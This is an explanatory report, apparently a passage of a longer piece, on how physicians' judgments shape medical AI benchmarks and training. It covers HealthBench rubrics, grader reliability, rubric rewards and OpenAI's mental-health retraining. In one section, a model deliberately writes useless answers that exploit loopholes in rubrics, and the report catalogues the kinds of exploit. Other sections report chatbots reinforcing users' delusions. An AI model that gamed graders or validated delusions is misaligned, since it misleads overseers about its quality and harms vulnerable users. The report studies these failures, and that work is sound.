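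Because a missed case triggers no alert, most complaints would probably have been about false alarms. In response, Epic or the hospital might have raised the alert threshold, which would have made the model miss more cases. The AUC showed that changing the threshold could not fix the problem, because the model ranked patients poorly. To calculate the AUC, the researchers needed the scores of patients nobody would have complained about.

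Individual reports could still have helped explain the model's failures. A nurse who reported that a patient's score jumped only after a doctor ordered antibiotics would have identified one of the model's main weaknesses. The full evaluation could then have shown how much that weakness mattered, but it required access to tens of thousands of records and people able to analyse them. An editorial published with the Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national treatment guidelines to local patients.

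## Physicians' scoring criteria as a reward: HealthBench

The Michigan researchers could compare Epic's scores with a recorded outcome, because each patient either developed sepsis or didn't. A chatbot's answer to a medical question rarely has such an outcome. The answer may mix correct and incorrect statements, and nobody may find out whether the user acted on it. Developers therefore pay physicians to judge answers, and use rubrics to turn those judgments into a score that software can calculate for any number of new answers.

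HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has the best-known medical rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations, so a criterion usually records what a physician wants from an answer rather than a failure the physician saw at work.

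### From a judgment to a score

A physician reads a conversation that ends with a user's question, then lists what a good reply would contain and which errors would do harm. Each item becomes a yes-or-no criterion for a grader, worth up to 10 points if desirable and down to −10 if not. In a sample on the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* page, an answer about insulin earns five points if it explains why the patient needs the drug.

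A rubric for the hospital pharmacist's question about a patient with failing kidneys might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a reduced dose because of the kidney result | +10 | Yes |
| Names the blood test to repeat, and when | +6 | No |
| Tells the pharmacist that no further monitoring is necessary | −8 | Yes |

A second language model, the grader, reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Software then adds the points for every criterion met and divides by the sum of the positive points:

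score = (10 − 8) / (10 + 6) = 2/16 = 12.5%

Meeting a negative criterion subtracts points from the numerator, but the denominator counts only positive criteria, so an answer that met only the third criterion would score −50%.

Other formulas would be just as defensible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scored HealthBench answers using a formula that gives credit for each error avoided. With that formula, the pharmacist's answer would get 10 of 24 points, or 42%. All the scores in the paper rose, because models avoid most of the listed errors. A HealthBench score is therefore useful for comparing answers graded in the same way, but means little as a percentage.

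Good points can also offset dangerous ones. An answer that met all three criteria would score 50%, even though it told the pharmacist to stop monitoring the patient. A harmless answer that only named the blood test would score 37.5%. Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba used a different rule in their own test of 2,500 cases. Each case has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. They chose ten because physicians' own answers met 10.2 on average. This rule stops a model from getting credit for a few scattered facts, but the test doesn't penalize unsafe advice. They leave adding such penalties to future work.

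*GAPS* (2025) objects to HealthBench's weights because the physicians did not have to explain why one criterion deserved 10 points and another 6, or link either to a clinical guideline. If the pharmacist's colleague had given the monitoring error −10, the same answer would have scored zero.

### How far physicians agree with each other and with the grader

OpenAI had physicians check a sample of answers against 34 criteria that several physicians had already endorsed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them just as often.

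OpenAI therefore used a stricter measure, macro F1. For each verdict, it calculates

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

and then averages the figures for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answered "met" would get 0.87 for the first and 0 for the second, an average of about 0.43. GPT-4.1 got 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

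That standard is not very high, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two graders, and two physicians who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.36, little better than in the earlier example of two pharmacists who called almost every dose safe.

Developers may not be able to fix this by dropping careless reviewers. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in leniency between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording had a larger effect, more than doubling the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding the patient's age or kidney function to a question may therefore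 settle more disputes than hiring stricter reviewers, although even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians also often disagreed on questions that could matter a great deal. They disagreed on 26% of cases about whether an answer handled a possible emergency properly, and on 30% of cases about whether an answer should have asked for more information.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more careful way to check a grader. Three senior physicians judged answers to 159 items without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement between those two. They would accept the grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included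 their average. A grader could meet this standard while doing worse than two of the three physicians.

Physicians' verdicts can also train the grader. Zheng and colleagues used 52,209 of them to train a small model to apply criteria as physicians do. This training changes the grader's parameters, but it affects those of the model that answers questions only if someone then uses the grader's scores as a reward.

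### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians rather than to the general public. It has 525 tasks in consultation, writing and medical research, chosen from 15,079 candidates. The contributors were 190 physicians in 50 countries, and at least three of them reviewed each task.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians wrote the conversations. About a third came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their share of the candidates. Both choices leave room for better models to improve, but they also mean that the average score does not estimate how a model performs in everyday clinical use.

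The official score includes a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = rubric score − 0.0147 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

A 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 percentage points, and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.9. If the answer about the kidney patient were 4,000 characters long, its score would fall from 12.5% to 6.6%.

| Source of the answers | Adjusted score | Published |
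|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | At Astra's release |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | At Astra's release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | At Astra's release |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |

The software company Vellum compiled the first three figures, and The Decoder reported the rest.

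The 11-point gap between the two GPT-5.4 entries illustrates that a score can rise without any change to a model's parameters. ChatGPT for Clinicians adds tools such as medical literature search, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the clinical product and how much from the test's design.

Physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access. A score this low can reflect omissions as well as errors, because a physician answering a colleague may leave out points that seem obvious, and the rubric credits only what appears in the text. Physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study met only 34% of the criteria, which other physicians had written.

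### From a test to a reward

Developers can use a rubric as a test, which produces a score for people to read, or as a reward, which changes the model's parameters. A high score on the rubrics that trained a model may only show that the model has learned what earns points on them.

Training usually compares several answers to one prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers to the pharmacist's question and the grader applies the three criteria above.

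| Criteria met | Score | Score minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced dose, blood test | 1.00 | +0.44 |
| Reduced dose | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| Reduced dose, blood test, "no monitoring" error | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Reduced dose, "no monitoring" error | 0.13 | −0.44 |

Training then changes the parameters to make the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest effect on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Unlike direct preference optimization, it can use how much the scores of many answers differ, and it doesn't require anyone to write a perfect answer.

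The third answer could also be reinforced, because each score is compared with the group's average. If the other three had all scored 0.13, the average would be 0.22 and the third answer would be 0.28 above it. The model would become more likely to recommend a reduced dose, but also to tell pharmacists not to monitor the patient.

Researchers outside OpenAI have used HealthBench's public rubrics as rewards. Their evidence is stronger when the test differs more from the training data.

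- *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 1,000. This catches a model that has memorised answers, but the same group of physicians wrote both sets of rubrics. The results are averages of five training runs.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) kept HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, for testing and trained on the rest. It used one run per setting, so it cannot show how much of a difference is luck.
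- *RubricsTree* (2026) both trained and tested on HealthBench Consensus, a subset limited to criteria that physicians widely accept. Agreed criteria make a steadier reward, but a gain on them shows little about disputed cases.
- *Health-SCORE* (2026) also tested its models on a separate medical benchmark with different data and rubrics, where its method did better than the alternatives.

Health-SCORE selects relevant criteria for each prompt from a shared set. On held-out HealthBench conversations, models trained this way were competitive with models trained on the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. If this holds more widely, a physician's criterion about checking kidney function could help train a model to answer questions about many drugs, without anyone having to write a new rubric for each drug.

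The time it takes to write new rubrics is a strong incentive to reuse existing ones. Zheng and colleagues estimate that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each of their cases, depending on its difficulty. That comes to about 30,000 hours for all 2,500 cases, not counting independent review.

### Telling a bad model from a bad task

A developer can avoid this cost by having a model write both the tasks and the rubrics. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, Microsoft Research and Johns Hopkins, tested this on HealthBench Professional. The researchers gave the model that wrote the training tasks only a general description of the benchmark, and kept the physicians' 525 tasks for testing.

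A low score on a model-written task can mean the model failed or the task was bad. Dai and colleagues use another language model, which they call an analyst, to read samples of graded answers and give one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What it could mean for the kidney question | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a fair task | The prompt contained the kidney result, but the answer gave the standard dose | Give this error more weight in future rubrics |
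| The task generator was at fault | The prompt omitted the kidney result, or the rubric required an outdated dose | Change the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics |
| The model succeeded | The answer reduced the dose and arranged monitoring | Write harder tasks |

This is much the same decision an engineer has to make about a practitioner report. But the analyst is a language model, and no physician has to confirm its verdicts. If the analyst and the task generator make the same error about a drug, the analyst may classify a defective task as fair.

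A further step checks each rubric for loopholes before training. One copy of a model sees the rubric and writes the most useless answer it can that still scores well. Another copy answers honestly without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system adds criteria that separate the two and tries again, up to twice. By this standard, almost 99% of the model-written tasks had loopholes.

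One task asked how to prevent a stroke in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls and bleeding. An answer miscalculated the stroke risk, giving one point for age where the scale gives two. It also recommended a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban without knowing the patient's weight or kidney function, which help determine whether the lower dose is justified. The original rubric penalised neither error. After the system added criteria for both, the average reward on that task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

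The method improved results on tasks written by experts. A model with 27 billion parameters scored 37.4 on HealthBench Professional before training. Training on unrepaired tasks added 1.8 points, and the full method added 14.2. On HealthBench Hard, which the researchers used for neither training nor validation, the model rose from 14.3 to 24.6. It also improved from 18.9 to 25.5 on a set of finance and legal tasks, so it had probably learned something more general than the habits of HealthBench's physicians.

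The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. For a smaller model, most of the advantage over training on unrepaired tasks came from writing, such as referral letters, where the score rose from 19.9 to 59.0. Consultation and research improved by only half a point each. These results are more encouraging for a hospital that wants better discharge letters than for one that wants better advice about doses.

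Repairs also left many loopholes open. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In a third of them, the high-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered. Another 29% relied on loose wording, such as a criterion that an answer could meet just by mentioning a topic. In 14%, the answer that the rubric counted as right was wrong, outdated or only one of several acceptable choices.

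Physicians may write better rubrics than models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria raised a grader's accuracy by about 27%. But physicians cannot list every possible error either, and about three-quarters of HealthBench's criteria reward something an answer includes. A model trained on these criteria can still learn that adding material usually raises its score.

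For tasks carried out in software, a program can check part of the work without a grader. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which models retrieve information and take actions in a simulated health record. A run succeeds only if a program finds the right changes in the record and the written work passes its rubric, so a model could not pass by writing that it had ordered a kidney test when it hadn't.

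### When the specialists are wrong

Developers often ask several specialists to judge the same answer. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority makes about half as many errors as a single reviewer. But if they all make the same errors, for example because they learned the same outdated dose, the majority is also right only 80% of the time. If half of each reviewer's errors are shared, all three are wrong on the same 10% of answers, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time, so the vote loses more than a quarter of its benefit.

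Adding reviewers can't correct an error that all of them share, but using reviewers trained in different countries or checking against a current guideline might. Most of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had only two reviewers, so a majority vote couldn't settle a disagreement.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how many errors can survive expert review. Specialists competing for prize money wrote its 2,500 difficult academic questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later had experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The organisers also started a version of the exam that they correct over time. The two figures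 come from different methods and sets of questions, but either is high enough to distort a comparison of good models.

The exam's selection method probably made the problem worse. Organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, and a model will seem to fail any question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the models failed and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

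HealthBench Professional favors difficult tasks, which creates a similar risk because a mistaken criterion also makes a task look hard. Review by at least three physicians should remove many such mistakes, but not those the physicians share. Zheng and colleagues also selected for difficulty, keeping only cases on which leading models had scored 50% or less.

A specialist may also have a chatbot do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. These workers were not vetted specialists, so the figure can't be applied to physicians. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that contributors to a Scale AI programme meant for experts had submitted gibberish and AI-generated text. Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google, disputed the article and said it had removed such material before delivery.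 There appears to be no published estimate for physicians who write rubrics.

AI-written judgments undermine majority votes in particular. If three physicians each consult the same chatbot and accept its answer, the developer has paid for three independent opinions but received only the chatbot's. A model trained on their verdicts would learn the chatbot's errors, which would appear to have the physicians' unanimous support.

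### What OpenAI's physicians changed

OpenAI has published more about its use of physicians than about any other way professional judgment reaches its models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The physicians look for errors, missing context, excessive confidence and failures to recommend urgent care, and their feedback becomes rubrics. OpenAI had also used specialist reviewers for its October 2025 mental health update.

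The June account describes those rubrics mainly as a way for researchers to measure progress. In January, OpenAI (2026) had written that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". Together, these statements suggest that OpenAI uses the physicians' work in both testing and training, but it has not disclosed how many reviews it used in training or which rubrics it kept only for testing.

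The main evidence of improvement comes from real use. OpenAI runs automated monitors that flag possible factual errors in ChatGPT's answers about health. In June it reported that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. Unlike a count of complaints, this figure is a rate, drawn from billions of health messages a week, and it doesn't depend on users noticing errors. An improvement around that time is plausible because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a new model for free users, in May.

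But OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a fall of 71% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. It also did not report how often physicians agreed with the monitors' flags, or how many errors the monitors missed. A change in the questions people asked could also have affected the rate.

Shorter answers could also explain the drop in the share of flagged answers. If each factual statement has a 1% chance of being flagged, an answer with 20 statements has an 18.2% chance of at least one flag, and an answer with ten has a 9.6% chance. Halving the number of statements would cut the flagged share almost in half without making any statement more accurate. OpenAI has not reported that its answers became shorter, but reporting an error rate per statement would have ruled out this explanation.

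In a study of 3,500 responses, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both older models and physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. The panel found fewer missed warning signs and fewer failures to ask for context. These ratings are better evidence of quality than the monitors provide, because physicians judged the answers. If OpenAI trained the model on rubrics from the same physician network, though, the ratings would partly measure how well the model had learned that network's preferences.

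None of this shows what share of the improvement came from physicians. OpenAI credits both better general models and its physician-led work, and the timing doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI reported 600,000 reviews in January, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reported more than 700,000 in April. In June OpenAI wrote that a physician reviewed a new response "every few minutes". At one every three minutes, physicians would have added about 27,000 reviews between late April and the June announcement, or 4% of the total. The sudden fall in flags therefore can't be due to a sudden increase in reviewing, although the May model may have been the first to benefit from much of the earlier work.

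Dai and colleagues' model gained 14 points on physicians' rubrics without training on any physician-written tasks, so a higher HealthBench score is not evidence that physicians' feedback was in the training data. To measure what that feedback contributed, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same model, one with it and one without, and have other physicians compare the answers blind. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

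The network also differs from a reporting system because its members mostly judge examples that OpenAI has selected or had them write, and don't report errors from their own practice. A carefully chosen set of examples can cover rare emergencies that a single physician might not meet in years. But it can miss faults that nobody thought to include, such as a hospital's software dropping a patient's kidney test result before it reaches the model.

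OpenAI came closer to using practitioner reports when it tested ChatGPT for Clinicians before release. Physicians used it in their daily work for 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts as one response, about 28 did not get that rating. Those responses would be especially useful to a developer because they came from physicians' real work. OpenAI does not appear to have published what went wrong in them or whether it changed the model in response. The physicians may also have missed some errors, as the emergency doctors did with wrongly expanded abbreviations.

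A newer test again used selected tasks. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that physicians rated GPT-6 Astra's work as clinically safe on 99% of 325 simulated tasks in a health-record inbox. One task was to draft instructions on ibuprofen for the carers of a child with a fracture. Such tests can be repeated on every new model, but they would cover the hospital pharmacist's near miss only if somebody on the panel thought of a similar case.

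## Mental health clinicians and the October 2025 ChatGPT update

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to respond better to people in mental distress. It published results from before and after the change, which few developers have done for training that draws on professionals' judgment.

### Who reported the failures

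Most of the early public reports came from people who were not using ChatGPT for professional work. Journalists described users whose long conversations with chatbots had fed their delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of those conversations preceded a psychiatric admission, a suicide or an act of violence. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) mentions heavy chatbot users who arrived at clinics with emerging psychosis or mania, but cautions that it is hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed to the illness. A psychiatrist who sees the patient but not the conversation can tell a developer little about what the model did wrong.

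*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of an American health system and found psychosis linked to AI use in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. Many of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing with its users too readily. The study compares its figure with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the similarity means little because the study counted patients and OpenAI counted messages. The study's figure is also probably too low, since doctors can record chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

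### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, change the model and the product, and measure again.

OpenAI defined three problem areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, in which attachment to the chatbot displaces a person's relationships or obligations. It wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and the desired and undesired answers. One published example of a desired answer responds to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer takes the fear seriously but states that no aircraft can do this, then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line.

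Measurement was difficult because such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a figure of 900 million weekly users, 0.07% of whom would be 630,000 people. If 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would find 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. For this reason OpenAI also tests its models on collections of especially difficult conversations.

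OpenAI post-trained the model after outside experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies. It also expanded access to crisis lines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, none of which changes a model's parameters.

The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's wider physician network. Each did one or more of four tasks:

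- writing ideal answers to mental health prompts
- analysing the model's answers from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of answers from different models
- giving general advice on OpenAI's approach

OpenAI has written that the guides help it teach the model, but it has not said which of the clinicians' answers and ratings it used for training and which it used only for testing.

### The results

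| Area | Undesired answers, as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: share of compliant answers, August to October | Estimated failures in live traffic, compared with August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | About 80% fewer |

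The automated results look even better when expressed as reductions in failures. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Failures fell by 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. In two of the three areas, clinicians therefore found less than half the improvement measured by the automated test.

One reason is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. If that version was already better than GPT-4o, some of the improvement the clinicians saw came before October. OpenAI also gave no starting rates for the clinicians' ratings, so the percentages don't show how many undesired answers remained.

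The choice of test prompts probably exaggerated the improvement in the automated scores. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The scores therefore don't measure everyday failure rates, and the tests put the older models at a disadvantage. This kind of selection can have a large effect. Moore and colleagues selected harmful passages from real conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, and found delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the chatbots' original replies. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, the figure was 50.3%, although nobody had retrained the model to fix the problem. Differences between the original product and the rerun may explain part of the drop.

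The automated grader is a language model that checks answers against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI used the same guides to teach ChatGPT and to track its performance, so if a guide gave bad advice about mania, training on it would make the answers worse while the score went up.

The largest improvements came on the two tests introduced with this update, for mental health and emotional reliance. On two older self-harm tests, failures fell by 47% and 44%. The new tests were also unstable. Sixteen days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed the August model's emotional reliance score as 0.688, up from 0.507. The model was the same, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the grading, as it had warned it might.

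The live-traffic figures come closest to what users experienced, but they depend on the detector and the guides. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, so retraining may account for only part of the fall.

### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, and how much depends on how many answers they rejected. If each clinician rejected half of them, they would agree on 50% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but has not published the share of answers the clinicians rejected.

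Disagreement may also help explain why the clinicians reported smaller improvements. Suppose undesired answers really fell from 40% to 10%, but each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians would then agree on 74.5% of answers, in the middle of OpenAI's range. They would report a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a 49% reduction instead of the true 75%.

But psychiatrists' disagreements are not all random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicide, and least about those involving attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

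Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed for consistent reasons. One wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2 for setting boundaries. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view. Three psychiatrists cannot represent the profession, and eight five-point scales leave more room for disagreement than OpenAI's choice between desirable and undesirable. But hiring more reviewers would not resolve a disagreement about what a chatbot should do.

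Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so the training label on roughly one answer in four depends on which clinician gives it. A majority vote would remove the inconsistency by teaching the model the more common view, but it would not show that the minority was wrong. The rule for handling disagreement also affects how reliable an automated grader appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

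OpenAI has not published a rule for settling such disagreements. It writes the guides and chooses the training data, so in practice it makes the final decision, with clinicians as advisers. In the aircraft example, for instance, the reply suggests outside help but ends by inviting the frightened user to keep talking to ChatGPT. Another clinician might have wanted it to recommend a break from the chatbot.

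### What the clinicians contributed

The new model did better, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' material and how much from the rest of the update. OpenAI has not reported on a version of the October model trained without that material.

The GPT-5.1 addendum allows a rough comparison with GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that the October update did not cover. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466 on the mental health test, while the updated default model scored 0.944. This gap makes it more likely that the October training raised the default model's score, rather than a general improvement across OpenAI's models. A month before the update, OpenAI had announced that it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Thinking because that model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and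 people in crisis* (2025). But after the update, the default model was the safer choice, at least on this test.

Other results suggest the clinicians' work only partly explains the improvement. The October addendum covers nine categories unrelated to mental health, and the new model did better in eight of them. Its score for avoiding exploitative sexual content, for example, rose from 0.785 to 0.910. Psychiatrists' answers about delusions are unlikely to have caused that. The update probably included other safety training, which may have improved the mental health answers too.

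OpenAI could isolate the clinicians' contribution by training one copy of the August model on guides written by its staff alone, and another on the same guides after clinicians had revised them. The difference between the two copies would measure the value of the revisions. A third copy, trained on the revised guides and the clinicians' ideal answers, would show what those answers added. Clinicians from outside the project would need to rate responses from all three copies blind. Even this experiment would miss some of the clinicians' influence, such as any advice about which problems to tackle first.

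### Tests of later models

The improvement partly faded within six weeks. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, had a failure rate of 11.7% on the mental health test, up from 5.6%, and 5.5% on the emotional reliance test, up from 1.4%. OpenAI called these slight regressions and released the model. Early measurements in live traffic suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

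Some independent criticism of ChatGPT concerns models that predate the update. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers from all three versions tested. The researchers called these rates unacceptable in a clinical context, according to Psychiatric News. The study appeared in March 2026, but the researchers had tested the models in August 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026), so the results do not show whether the October training worked.

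*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November and December 2025. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was developing psychosis. GPT-5.1 Instant first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 7, compared with day 22 for GPT-4o. But it never advised the user to spend less time with the chatbot, which is consistent with the choice in OpenAI's published example. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice from day 3 onwards, which the researchers considered premature. They ran only one conversation with each model, so a second run might have gone differently.

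Moore and colleagues tested models on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, in a study partly funded by OpenAI. GPT-5.4, a later model, showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, and encouraged or assisted harm in fewer than 1%. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated from its own test that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations.

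*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reported less favourable results, with harmful answers to 12% of self-harm and suicide prompts from GPT-5, 44% from GPT-5.1 and 29% from GPT-5.2. The paper compares these models with Ash, a competing mental health chatbot that scored 0.4%, so the choice of test may favour Ash. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o and referred people to outside help more appropriately, but still rarely challenged the delusions. It also found differences between the chat product and the version that programmers use, and between tests of the same model on different dates. These differences may be one reason the studies disagree.

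Clinicians outside the programme have also questioned whether advice is enough. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that AI companies' safety teams consult clinicians but have less power than growth teams, whose success depends on how much people use the product. OpenAI's figures don't show which of the clinicians' recommendations the company rejected, so they can't be used to rebut this objection.

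### Changes and lawsuits in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long mental health conversations. It also planned to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user might need support.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that becomes clear only over several conversations. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them if a serious risk arises later. Clinicians advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long ChatGPT should use it. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but the company again did not give the starting rate.

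OpenAI's February post also reported that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. By 1 December, 33 lawsuits had been coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October.

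Families who sue may have full chat transcripts, which a psychiatrist's report usually lacks. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a father whose 15-year-old son died describes how often particular words appeared in the boy's conversations with ChatGPT. An engineer could rerun a full transcript and turn it into a regression test, much as Moore and colleagues did with theirs. OpenAI has written that it will keep improving its technology independently of any litigation, and it does not appear to have linked any model change to a particular case.

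## Clinicians' corrections to AI-drafted notes

The psychiatrists who wrote ideal answers for OpenAI had to set aside time for it, but other clinicians produce something similar in the course of their paperwork. They use an ambient scribe, software that records a conversation with a patient and has a language model draft the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. A vendor that keeps the conversation, the draft and the signed note has a prompt, a worse answer and a better one, which make a preference pair like the hospital pharmacist's.

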